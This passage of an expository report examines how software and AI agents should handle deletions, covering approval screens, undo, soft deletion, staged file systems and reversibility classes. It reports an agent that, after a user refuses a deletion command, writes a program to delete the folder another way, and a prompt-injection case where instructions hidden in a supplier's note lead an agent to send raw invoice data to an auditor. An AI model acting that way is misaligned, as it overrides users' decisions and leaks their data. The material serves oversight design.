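A program can show the user the list first through a dry run, in which it reports what it would do without doing it. The command "git clean" deletes files that Git isn't tracking, which Git usually can't restore. Adding "-n" makes it print lines such as "Would remove notes.txt" and leave everything in place. The user then runs the command again with "-f" in place of "-n" to delete the files. Git rebuilds the list on the second run, so it may also delete a file that appeared after the first.

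Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers and databases, can show users what it will delete before it deletes anything. The command "terraform plan" compares a written description of the desired system with the existing one and lists the differences, ending with a count such as "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". The user can then see that a small edit, such as turning on encryption for an existing database, would make Terraform delete the database and create an empty one. If the user saves the plan, Terraform can later carry out exactly those changes, and it refuses to do so if its record of the system has changed since.

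For personal files, a list with nothing preselected lets the owner choose item by item what to delete. A program that finds duplicate photos might show 40 pairs with an empty box beside each picture. If the user presses "Delete" without looking, nothing happens, whereas the same click would remove all 80 photos if every box were already ticked. An unticked list doesn't work for 4,000 pairs, because few people will tick that many boxes.

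Another form requires the user to type the name of what they are about to delete. GitHub does this before it deletes a repository, which holds a project's files and their history. Typing the name makes the user look at which project they have selected, so it could catch a mistake like that of the Railway customer who deleted the wrong one of two volumes. The phrase that APT required on Pop!_OS lacked this advantage because it was the same whatever the user was about to lose. Requiring a name is less useful if the user copies it from the screen or if two projects have nearly identical names.

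An agent can also work on a separate copy of the files and present one summary of net changes at the end. It might run 60 commands and create and delete many temporary files, but the summary would report only that four of the user's files had changed and two had been deleted. This spares the user a long series of prompts, but an early mistake can spoil all the work that depends on it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which found that 48 participants preferred confirmation at points during a task to confirmation only at the end. A final summary also comes too late for actions that can't be confined to the copy, such as sending an email.

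### What the reviewer needs to see

A person can approve a harmful removal because the request left out what mattered. Suppose an agent asks to run a script called "cleanup.py". The name suggests only that the script tidies something up. The agent should tell the user that the script will delete 312 files and list their actual locations, with the 12 in the Photos folder at the top. It should also say whether the user can restore each file, since the files might skip the recycle bin and the latest backup might be a week old. And it should explain why it chose these files. If it took them for leftovers from an earlier build, the user can see at once that the photos aren't leftovers.

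The reasons a language model gives for a deletion call for the same caution here as they did after the PocketOS deletion, so facts about what is deleted and what the deletion affects should come from a record of what the software did or will do.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built an approval screen on this principle. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this last request has no reason to refuse it.

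A deletion request can be misleading when the user sees it without the agent's earlier actions. For example, an agent might move the only copies of some photos into a folder called "temp" and, an hour later, ask to empty "temp". The request looks harmless unless the screen also shows that the agent moved the photos there.

The researchers' screen quotes the user's original restriction word for word. It shows the exact action, taken from a trusted record instead of the agent's description, and checks again if the details change after the review. It combines the relevant history and the proposed action in one statement, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," links that statement to the recorded events behind it, and marks any gaps in the evidence. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, because the researchers wanted the reviewer to make that judgement.

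Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media took part in the test, with 20 assigned to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made decisions about 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Interface | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
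| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The tool and the precise details it would use | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | The exact action, the original restriction and all earlier events in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence screen | The same facts as the log, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

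Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt. The consequence screen lowered them by a further 8.3 points, or 7.9 after adjustment for differences such as task type. Under the study's statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true adjusted effect lies between a 19.7-point reduction and a 3.8-point increase (the 95% credible interval). The reorganised screen may have helped, but the results are also consistent with it making no difference.

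Approvals of safe requests fell by only about six points from the first interface to the last, so reviewers did not simply become more suspicious of everything. The better screens did take longer. At the median times in the table, 50 decisions would take about 14 minutes with the conventional prompt and 28 with the consequence screen, which is a reason to save that screen for removals that matter.

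Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Unsafe requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps remained hard to judge, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 whether they saw the log or the consequence screen. The consequence screen also relies on software to find the consequence. In a separate test, the monitoring program detected 89.2% of 120 points where an action would have broken the user's rules, so a reviewer would have had no warning about the rest.

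The scenarios covered email, cloud documents and purchasing, and sessions lasted about 20 minutes. In ordinary use, unsafe requests are much rarer than one in two, and people may pay less attention after reviewing hundreds of harmless ones. The study is therefore stronger evidence about what to put on the screen than about how many wrong deletions people would catch.

One of Salerno and colleagues' main recommendations is that the screen show whether the user can undo the action, which none of the four principles requires. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents. They then surveyed 115 more to check the patterns they had found. The interviews covered how people understood an agent's actions, answered its requests for permission, and supervised it afterwards.

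The practitioners understood an agent mainly through what they could observe, such as its output, its changes to files and its logs. They were less sure what data it used and what else it did out of sight. How they answered a request depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. They were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access, and set firmer limits on destructive actions, sensitive data, privileged access and anything beyond the task they had assigned. A user often can't tell from the command alone whether any of those limits apply.

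Salerno and colleagues also recommend changing what software infers from a user's answer. A user who approves the same kind of request 20 times may be tired, so the software shouldn't treat those approvals as a lasting preference. Software can also misread a refusal. If a user refuses a command to delete a folder, an agent may write a short program that deletes it another way. The user may have meant that the agent should leave the folder alone, so the screen needs one option for refusing the command and another for forbidding the deletion altogether.

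These findings cover what practitioners believe they do, which can differ from how they behave when a prompt interrupts them. Half of the interviewees worked in Sweden, and all had technical jobs. If these professionals find an agent's actions hard to follow, people without a technical background probably need even clearer screens.

### When the user can't judge the file

The usual objection to prior review is that many users don't know what system files do. An owner knows which photos matter but may never have heard of svchost.exe, the Windows file that McAfee's scanner mistook for a virus. Showing them the file's name leaves the decision to them without helping them make it.

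In Dell's *What To Do When An On-Demand Security Scanner Finds Something*, a forum member recommended an approach in 2009 that requires little expertise. The user sets the scanner to alert them instead of acting on its own. When a routine scan finds something unexpected on a computer that is running normally, the user saves the scan report and chooses "Ignore" for the time being. The forum member reasoned that the computer will work as well after the scan as it did before, so the user has time to investigate.

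A more advanced user can upload a flagged file to a website that checks it with many scanners, or look on the product's support forum for others with the same alert. A beginner can post the report and ask for help. Vendors correct most false alarms quickly, so waiting a few days may settle whether the file is harmful. The user only has to recognise that they don't know what the file is and choose the least harmful option while they find out.

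The least harmful option depends on the file. Microsoft tells users who are unsure to quarantine the file, whereas the Dell guide advises investigating first, because quarantining an important system file can crash the computer. This happened to McAfee users about six months after the guide was last updated. Quarantine is usually better for an unfamiliar download, because the computer can run without it. If the computer is working and the file is in a Windows system folder, looking the file up first is safer, although some malware hides in those folders too.

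A computer that seems healthy is also weak evidence that a file is harmless. Programs that steal passwords are built to run without visible effects, and one that is already running keeps stealing them while the user waits for a reply on a forum. The advice to leave the file alone is safe only if the file isn't running, and a user who can't identify a system file is unlikely to know whether it is.

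Second opinions from other scanners are less independent than they look. In the March 2026 test by AV-Comparatives, 15 of the 20 products flagged some part of Thinkgrinder, a harmless software package. Several vendors license their detection technology from others, and AV-Comparatives reports that vendors increasingly assume a file is malware because competitors detect it. A user who saw 15 warnings would reasonably conclude that the file was dangerous. A lack of warnings can also mislead, because new malware may not be in any scanner's definitions yet.

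At ten minutes per file, looking up the 39 entries in the earlier example would take six and a half hours. Few people would finish, and those who gave up would have to accept or reject the remaining entries without knowing what they were.

The advice is also useless to someone who doesn't realise they need it, like Linus Sebastian when he approved the removal of his desktop environment on Pop!_OS.

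## The case for making removal reversible instead of asking

Some interface designers argue that software should let people undo a deletion instead of asking them to confirm it, because people often notice mistakes only after making them. Linus Sebastian could not tell from APT's list that he was about to lose his desktop, but the loss was obvious once it happened. Being able to reverse the installation then would have helped him more than the question he answered beforehand.

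Ben Shneiderman, the critic of the ten-level scale, holds a mild version of this view. *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design* (Shneiderman, 2016) gives the current wording of a list that dates from 1985, whose sixth rule is that actions should be reversible as far as possible. He writes that people who know they can undo an error worry less and are more willing to explore unfamiliar options. But his first rule, which calls for consistency, allows a limited number of exceptions, including a required confirmation before deletion.

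Other designers wanted to drop the question altogether. According to a summary in Salon (2000), the interface designer Jef Raskin argued that people stop thinking about procedures they repeat often, an effect known as habituation. After a few rounds of "Are you sure?" they click "OK" out of habit, even when they should click "Cancel". In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* (2005), Platt wrote that he had never seen anyone click "No" and be grateful for the question, and asked his readers whether they ever had.

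Raskin's son Aza set out the argument in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* (A List Apart, 2007). Someone who closes programs all day learns to click "Close" and then "OK" as a single gesture. When "OK" will discard unsaved work, they click both anyway and realise the mistake a moment later. A louder warning only makes people hurry to dismiss it. If they have to type something, they focus on the typing instead of the decision. Aza Raskin's example was the game Guild Wars, in which players had to type a character's name before deleting it. Typing a project's name on GitHub can still catch a wrong selection, but it doesn't make users reconsider whether they want to delete the project they meant to select.

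Raskin preferred Gmail's way of handling deletion to Google Calendar's. Gmail moved the message to the trash at once and displayed an "Undo" link, and the message stayed in the trash in case the user changed their mind later. Google Calendar asked for confirmation and then deleted the event permanently. Raskin sometimes confirmed the deletion of the wrong event and then had no way to find out which one he had lost.

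His evidence was everyday experience, not an experiment, and it concerned people's own clicks. In the comments under the article, one reader answered objections by saying that people who destroy their work almost always realise it within a second or two. That may be true of someone who has just pressed "Delete", but not of someone whose disk cleaner removed an old recording overnight, because that person did nothing and saw nothing happen. For automated removal, undo has to come with a notice and last much longer than a few seconds.

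### How the usual mechanisms work, and how they fail

A recycle bin protects only against deletions that go through it, and whoever controls the account can empty it. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company protects user data, reports that account hijackers commonly delete the owner's data before using the account to send spam. Third-party add-ons can also delete data.

Google therefore adds another layer of protection after the trash in its most popular office products. When a user empties the trash, the system "soft deletes" the items, marking them as deleted and hiding them from the user but keeping the data for a set period, commonly 15, 30, 45 or 60 days. Support staff can restore the items during that time. Noer and Roth (2024) compare a similar feature in Google's cloud storage to the recycle bin on a personal computer, but note that an accident in cloud storage may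 involve billions of items.

Soft deletion fails when a program can bypass it. Google found that its most devastating sudden data losses came from developers working on deletion code in a system they didn't know well. It recommends building the deletion delay into the storage service itself, so that new code can't easily get around it. Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway's 48-hour soft-deletion window covered deletions made through its dashboard but not through its API.

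Quarantine suits a suspicious download, but it fails when the computer can't run without the file.

Version history stores earlier states of a document or project. It works well for reversing unwanted edits, but Google found it of little use against most accidental deletions, partly because some systems delete an item's history along with the item. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git doesn't track files outside the project or files the programmer has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. An agent can also delete Git's history, as in the alleged junction case.

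Restoring a snapshot of a whole disk or folder brings back everything it contained, but can discard unrelated work done since. Work done between the latest snapshot and the accident is also lost, so frequent snapshots limit the damage. File systems that take snapshots easily, such as ZFS and Btrfs, use their own disk formats, so an owner has to move existing data onto them first.

Backups stored at another location protect against the widest range of accidents, including fire, but they are slow. In an example from Google, exporting a database to a file takes 40 minutes and backing up the file system beneath it takes hours, so the safest copy is also the oldest. A backup can also be broken without anyone knowing until they need it, so Google continuously tests its recovery procedures and says that only an actual restoration proves a backup works.

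Replication, which keeps several live copies of a database, protects against a failed disk or data centre. It doesn't replace any of these mechanisms, because if a program deletes a record by mistake, the system promptly deletes it from every copy.

### Staging an agent's changes

These mechanisms suit some losses better than others, and none was designed for a program that may run hundreds of commands in an hour. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS for such programs and presented it at SOSP 2026, an operating systems conference. It uses staging, which keeps proposed changes separate from the real files until a person commits or discards them.

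Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy the formatting of some code, and the formatting script also deletes the project's README file. With YoloFS, the work goes as follows:

1. The agent runs the script. YoloFS sits between the agent and the disk, so every change passes through it. When the script deletes the README, YoloFS marks that name as absent in its own map of the files and leaves the real README alone. When the script rewrites a code file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes the copy. Later commands in the session see the changed version, so the agent can carry on working.
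2. The script finishes. YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the command's effects: one file modified, one deleted.
3. The agent decides whether those effects make sense. If they don't, it can return to the snapshot before the script and try something else. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so the agent can also go forward again if returning was the mistake.
4. The agent finishes the task. YoloFS shows the user the net changes from the whole session. The user can commit them to the real files, abort the session, or leave the changes staged and decide later. The agent can neither commit nor abort.

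YoloFS covers the whole disk, not just the project folder, so it would only stage the deletions if an agent deleted Git's history or the user's home directory. It can't undo a read, such as when an agent opens a file containing a password, so by default it asks the user before the agent reads anything in the home directory. It shows the user the requested path, and the user's answer can become a rule for that path that applies to any command the agent tries next. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the read.

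Staging applies Raskin's argument to agents, because commands run first and the user judges their results afterwards. With YoloFS, the user still approves each change before it reaches the real files, but no longer has to predict a command's effects from its text.

### What the tests of YoloFS found

The researchers first gave agents 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code style checker deleted source files, and a packaging command deleted the code it had packaged. In some tasks, the agent could foresee the damage by reading one short script. In others, the destructive instructions were several scripts deep, or in a compiled program with no readable source code.

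Without YoloFS, Claude Code did the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other task, it disassembled the compiled program and asked the user before running it. Codex asked for permission in every task, but its prompt showed only the command, so the researchers didn't count this as preventing harm. Copilot caught the problem in one task, and Gemini avoided damage in two only because it failed to run the command.

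With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks, although the researchers had not told it to look for anything destructive. In the code-style task, it saw that the command had deleted two files, judged this odd for such a tool, and undid the deletions. The list of effects evidently gave the model information it had lacked, including what the compiled programs had done to the files.

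In the other three tasks, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job. One deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original, which the agent described as normal for a deployment. An installer overwrote the user's settings with defaults, and a repair tool reset two configuration files. YoloFS kept these changes staged, so a user could still have rejected them. But no users took part in the test, so it didn't measure how many would have spotted a deleted source folder in the final list. The researchers also kept the projects to between 10 and 41 lines of code so that the agent could inspect them easily. In a large project, a harmful deletion might be listed among thousands of expected changes.

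A second test measured interruptions during 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. A program answered every prompt by allowing the action.

| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Interruptions per task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions without reducing its success. Codex interrupted just as rarely, but it let the agent write freely inside the project folder, where YoloFS would have staged the changes. The interruption count includes only the times the agent had to wait for an answer, not the time a user would spend reviewing changes before committing them.

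YoloFS also works only on files. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that agents change databases and cloud services too, but treat protecting those as a separate problem. YoloFS could not have staged the request that deleted PocketOS's volume, because the deletion happened on Railway's machines. Customers depend on the cloud provider to build in a delay before such deletions become permanent.

### Five classes of reversibility

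A designer who wants software to act without asking whenever a person can undo the result has to know which actions can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes for the actions of AI agents. The examples in the table come from the paper's registry of 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

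| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | List the changes waiting for the next Git commit | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a complete record of the earlier state | Make a Git commit | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost, that leaves an acceptable result | Create a database table | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
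| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or effort without a clear limit | Clear the list of changes waiting for the next Git commit | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Run a command that changes database records | Never act without a person's authorisation |

Exact restoration, the standard for R1, has three conditions:

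- Someone or something recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person or program that needs to restore it can do so without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. PocketOS's data survived in Railway's disaster backups, but only Railway could retrieve it. After a user deletes a sent email from their mailbox, the recipient may still have a copy.

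An action's class also depends on what the software does beforehand. Deleting a private file with no other copy is irreversible, but it becomes restorable if the software first saves a copy, confirms that the copy exists, and states how long it will keep it. If the software can't make the copy, the deletion is still classed as irreversible. An action that the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4.

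Even a simple action can be reversible on one machine and irreversible on another. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab, and reopened it with the browser's own command. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari left the box empty. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor. An agent that closes a tab may therefore destroy a draft or do no harm, depending on the browser and on how the website stores what people type.

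The registry is only a draft, prepared with AI assistance. Sufi rated 148 of a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of these ratings matched the registry, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. Disagreement was greatest for R1, the class that matters most here, which would let an agent use a tool and report afterwards. Of the 31 tools the registry listed as R1, Sufi rated one R1, 15 R2, 10 R3 and 5 R4.

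The disagreements are weak evidence about which labels are right, because the reviewer was a co-author who had seen the AI system's suggestions. Some came from an unclear rule about side effects, such as whether an automatic notification counts as disclosure. Others depended on who could perform the recovery. Still, two AI-assisted passes over the same tools produced conflicting labels for what is restorable, so a designer shouldn't let an agent act freely based on the label alone.

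The classes also didn't reduce the number of questions. Waghmare and Sufi took records of 1,209 agent sessions without attacks and counted how often different rules would have stopped the agent to ask. A rule based on the classes would have stopped it 1,904 times, and a much simpler rule, which stops the agent before any action that changes something, would have stopped it 1,895 times. In a separate set of 29 attacks, the class-based rule covered every harmful action and the simpler rule covered 18, but the whole difference came from the class-based rule treating visits to web pages as possible leaks.

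The sessions were a poor test of reversibility, however. About 1,800 of the 1,904 questions arose in simulated customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, where both rules asked equally often. Saving copies of files beforehand removed only one question, because only one change in the ordinary sessions qualified. An agent that mostly edits its user's private files could probably replace more questions with copies, but these records can't show how many.

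### When a restore erases later work

Undo becomes harder when other people work on the same material. Readers of Raskin's article raised this in 2007. One used a shared text editor and sometimes deleted other people's paragraphs by accident. He couldn't decide how undo should behave, since someone else might already have typed something where the deleted paragraph had been.

Waghmare and Sufi had an agent change a text file, sometimes had a second writer edit it afterwards, and then tried to remove the agent's change in three ways. The simplest method restored the complete copy saved before the agent's edit. A more cautious method restored that copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's change. Each combination of edits and removal method gave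 the same result on all four versions of the file they tested.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Put back the whole copy | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | File restored | File restored | File restored |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Later edit erased | Left for a person to decide | Agent's change removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Later edit erased | Left for a person to decide | Left for a person to decide |

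Restoring the whole copy can therefore cause another wrong removal, and a check that compares the file with its original state would still pass. The same thing happened in a database where an agent created a table and another writer added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed the row.

Git's usual command for undoing a commit removes the latest one, whoever made it. If a colleague had committed something after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the project's main line of history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file stayed on the disk.

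In these tests, the later edits always came before the restoration began. The researchers didn't examine the further problems that would arise if two people were saving and restoring at the same time. YoloFS doesn't address these problems either. It gives several agents separate views of the same files and leaves other software to combine their work.

Software can handle many of these cases by checking for later changes before it restores anything. When the changes overlap, even a thoroughly reversible system has to ask a person to decide, but by then the person can see what went wrong and what they could lose by reversing it.

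### When a copy exists but the owner can't use it

In July 2009, nine months before McAfee's faulty update, a scanner from the company CA made a similar mistake with several parts of Windows. CA stressed that the files were recoverable because its scanner had only quarantined or renamed them. Robertson (2009), in *Glitch in antivirus software troubles PC users*, spoke to a retired computer consultant who recognised the files as parts of Windows but still needed about six hours to get his machine working again. Other users might have had to rename files by hand or ask the company for a tool.

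A photo can stay in quarantine until its owner restores it, but a computer that loses a vital file stops working immediately, and restoring the file later doesn't make up for the hours of downtime. The restore command for system files should also run from outside the affected system, such as from a separate recovery disk. Leaving the file alone would be even better, which is why McAfee added a whitelist.

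Backups stored with the original are another weak point, and PocketOS's disappeared from view along with its volume. Google's general rule is that protecting against a failure in one component requires a copy that doesn't depend on it. A fault in the software that runs disks, for example, is unlikely to affect copies on tape. With an AI agent, the backup often needs to be out of reach of the credential that can delete the original.

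The retention period can also run out before anyone notices the loss. In a study of 19 of its own data recoveries, Google found that the hardest involved gradual corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went into use. One example began on 6 February 2012, when Google Music first ran a new program for erasing tracks that users had deleted. On 6 March, a user complained that the player was skipping songs. By 8 March, engineers knew that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 audio tracks belonging to 21,000 people.

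A 15-day retention period would have ended long before the complaint, and a 30-day period would have ended the day after it for tracks lost in the first run. Google had backups on tape, but only for 436,223 of the tracks. Recovering those took nearly seven days and more than 5,000 tapes, trucked in from off-site storage. A contractor left out 1,862 of the tapes at first, and 17 were faulty. Most of the roughly 161,000 tracks that Google had not yet backed up came from its own store, which still had the originals. The rest were users' own recordings, which had to be uploaded again from the users' computers.

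The period for which a system keeps deleted items has to cover the time needed to restore them as well as the time needed to notice the loss. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* (2024) estimates that its system restores about 10 million items an hour. A customer who lost a billion items would need about 100 hours, or just over four days. If the system kept deleted items for seven days, the customer would have less than three days to notice the loss and start restoring them. Google Cloud recommends a longer period for very large collections.

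Google says that people report or detect the majority of hijacked accounts and damaged data within 60 days, and it sees little reason to keep soft-deleted data for longer. That figure comes from services with many active users, who complain when something is missing. A folder of family videos might go unopened for two years. Automatic checks can help a company find problems sooner, and Gmail's detect inconsistent data within 24 hours. But these checks look for broken records, so they can't detect that a cleanly deleted video was one the owner wanted.

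Keeping a copy doesn't help once information has reached someone else. If an agent publishes a customer list, deleting the page restores the company's website, but anyone who read the list still knows what was on it. The company can only prevent a disclosure or accept its consequences. A short delay before sending can substitute for undo, as one of Raskin's readers suggested for email written in anger. Another reader objected that many people use email for urgent business. The delay also helps only if someone reconsiders in time.

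### The cost of keeping what people delete

To make a removal reversible, software has to keep a copy of the data, so even a correct removal is incomplete. Someone who deletes a medical record or an intimate photo may want it gone at once, and an intruder or a court might obtain the copy kept for the owner to restore.

Deletion can take months to complete. According to Google Cloud (2024), a customer's deletion request may be followed by a recovery period of up to 30 days. Removing the data from active systems generally takes about two months from the request, and backups can retain it for about six. Providers can shorten this delay by encrypting the data and destroying the key. This makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups, so a mistaken deletion can no longer be reversed.

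Google Music's accident arose from this conflict. Google ran the program that deleted the wrong tracks because it had promised to erase files within a reasonable time after users deleted them. As the service grew, engineers made the program faster to keep that promise, which made two of its stages more likely to overlap and remove the wrong data. While they looked for the fault, the engineers were under pressure to restart the program because other users were waiting for the deletions they had requested.

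Keeping deleted data also costs money. Google Cloud began charging its normal storage prices for soft-deleted data in September 2024, after a promotional period. The expense is small for documents that people keep for years. It is much higher for a system that creates and discards temporary data all day, since a long retention period could leave it storing far more deleted data than live data. A disk cleaner that moves files to a bin on the same disk also frees no space until the bin is emptied.

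In the comments on Raskin's article, a reader who raised the privacy objection was told that software could tell people how long they had to undo a deletion, for instance ten minutes. Ten minutes is enough for someone who has just clicked the wrong button. But when software deleted the file, the owner may need weeks, and someone who wants a file destroyed may not be willing to wait that long. One retention period can't serve both, so the software needs a separate command for permanent deletion that only a person should be able to use.

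## The case for asking only when the risk justifies it

Software can't make every removal reversible, so it sometimes has to ask first. But each question interrupts the user, and most of the answers would be "yes". Whether to ask depends on how likely the removal is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do, compared with the disruption of asking.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings. LookOut read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them about the calendar. It could then fill in an appointment, ask the user whether to do so, or do nothing.

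The expected value of each of these options is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Acting is best if the user wants an appointment and worst if they don't. Asking usually falls in between, since it is slower than making a wanted appointment but less annoying than making an unwanted one. As the probability that the user wants an appointment rises, the best option changes from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting.

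Horvitz uses the term "threshold probabilities" for the two points where the best option changes. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted appointment window does more harm when the user is concentrating, so the software should then be surer that the user wants a window before opening one. LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

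Horvitz described a design and did not measure whether the thresholds left users better off. LookOut's mistakes also did little harm, because a user could just close the calendar. The same reasoning applies to deletion, but the harm from a wrong deletion can be hundreds of times greater than the benefit of a right one.

### The value of asking about a deletion

Five quantities determine whether software should ask before it removes an item:

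- *p* is the probability that the item is unwanted.
- *b* is the benefit of removing it, including any harm that the removal prevents.
- *L* is the loss if the owner wanted it.
- *c* is the cost of asking, including the user's time and any harm caused by the delay.
- *h* is the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong removals that the reviewer stops.

Leaving the item alone counts as 0. If the software acts without asking, the expected value is

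*pb* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

If it asks, the reviewer stops some of the wrong removals and lets the rest through, so the expected value is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*L* − *c*.

The difference between the two is (1 − *p*)*hL* − *c*. Asking is therefore better than acting when (1 − *p*)*hL*, the loss the reviewer can be expected to prevent, is greater than *c*, the cost of the question.

Suppose a disk cleaner is 99.9% sure that a file is unwanted. Deleting an unwanted file gains 1 unit, deleting a wanted one loses 500, and asking the user loses 0.1. Deleting without asking has an expected value of 0.999 − 0.5, or 0.499. Asking a reviewer who catches every mistake raises that to 0.999 − 0.1, or 0.899. But if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of wrong removals, the rate in one experiment, the expected value of asking is about 0.467, which is lower than that of deleting without asking. Asking is better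 only if the reviewer catches more than 20% of wrong removals.

Asking must also be better than leaving the file alone. The table shows which option is best as *p* changes, with *b*, *L* and *c* held at the same values as before.

| Catch rate | Leave the file if *p* is | Ask if *p* is | Remove without asking if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 10% | 10% to 99.98% | above 99.98% |
| 90% | below 98.2% | 98.2% to 99.98% | above 99.98% |
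| 50% | below 99.64% | 99.64% to 99.96% | above 99.96% |
| 13.6% | below 99.79% | 99.79% to 99.85% | above 99.85% |

The software should ask about almost every doubtful file if the reviewer is perfect, but only when *p* falls within a range of 0.06 percentage points if the reviewer catches 13.6% of mistakes. Below a catch rate of about 10%, it should never ask. It should leave in place most of the files it would have asked a perfect reviewer about. At *p* = 99%, for example, deleting the file without asking is worth −4.01, asking the reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes is worth −3.43, and leaving the file is worth 0. Software with inattentive reviewers should therefore remove fewer files as well as ask less often.

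Reversibility changes the answer by reducing *L*. If the owner can easily restore the file and a mistake loses 2 units instead of 500, removing it without asking is worth 0.997, while asking even a perfect reviewer is worth only 0.899. Asking would then be worthwhile only if the software were less than 95% sure.

The attention that asking requires also depends on how and when the software asks. If a list of 50 files takes as much attention as five separate prompts, the attention per file falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the break-even catch rate falls from 20% to 2%. That saving disappears if people skim the list. Horvitz found that several users spent longer on longer messages before opening the calendar, so LookOut waited longer after those messages to make its offers. If a user ignored one of its questions, LookOut withdrew the question and did nothing. For a deletion, the equivalent is to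 keep the file until someone answers.

### Reviewers who refuse correct removals

The formula so far assumes that reviewers never refuse a correct removal. In practice they sometimes do, especially when a prompt is unclear or alarming. If *g* is the share of correct removals that a reviewer refuses, asking is worth

*p*(1 − *g*)*b* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*L* − *c*,

and it beats acting only when (1 − *p*)*hL* is greater than *c* + *pgb*. In the disk cleaner example, a reviewer who refuses a tenth of the correct removals needs a catch rate of about 40%, twice the earlier figure.

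These refusals do much more harm when the item is active malware. If *b* is 100, a reviewer who refuses a tenth of the correct removals causes an average loss of about 10 units per file. Catching every mistaken removal would prevent a loss of only 0.5 units per file, so the scanner shouldn't ask.

Hossain and colleagues' tests of approval screens provide more realistic values for *h* and *g*. With the conventional prompt, reviewers stopped 45% of unsafe requests and refused 8.3% of safe ones. With a screen that explained an action's consequences, they stopped 75.8% and refused 14.2%. In the disk cleaner example, asking is worth 0.541 with the conventional prompt and 0.636 with the explanatory screen. But decisions on the explanatory screen took about twice as long. If that doubles *c*, the value of asking with that screen falls to 0.536, slightly below the value with the conventional prompt.

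When the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 500, the slower, clearer screen is worth 0.415 even after accounting for the extra time it takes, compared with 0.266 for the conventional prompt. It is therefore worth using for valuable files but not for ordinary ones. Both screens would probably do worse in everyday use, where unsafe requests are rarer.

### Which cases to hand over

In 1970, C. K. Chow described a similar rule for pattern recognition programs that classify items, such as printed characters, and can reject an item so that a person deals with it. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and *t* for a rejection. If the program's most likely answer has a probability *m* of being correct, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *m*, so the program should reject the item whenever 1 − *m* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.05, for instance, the program should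 answer only when *m* is at least 0.95.

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, so it doesn't account for whether the person will do any better. This can send people the cases they are worst at. In an invented example, a scanner judges system files correctly 90% of the time and personal files 95% of the time, while its user is right about 60% of system files and 99% of personal ones. If the scanner refers every file for which its confidence is below 92%, the user gets the system files, and accuracy on them drops from 90% to 60%. The scanner should have judged the system files itself and referred the personal ones, despite its higher confidence on the personal files.

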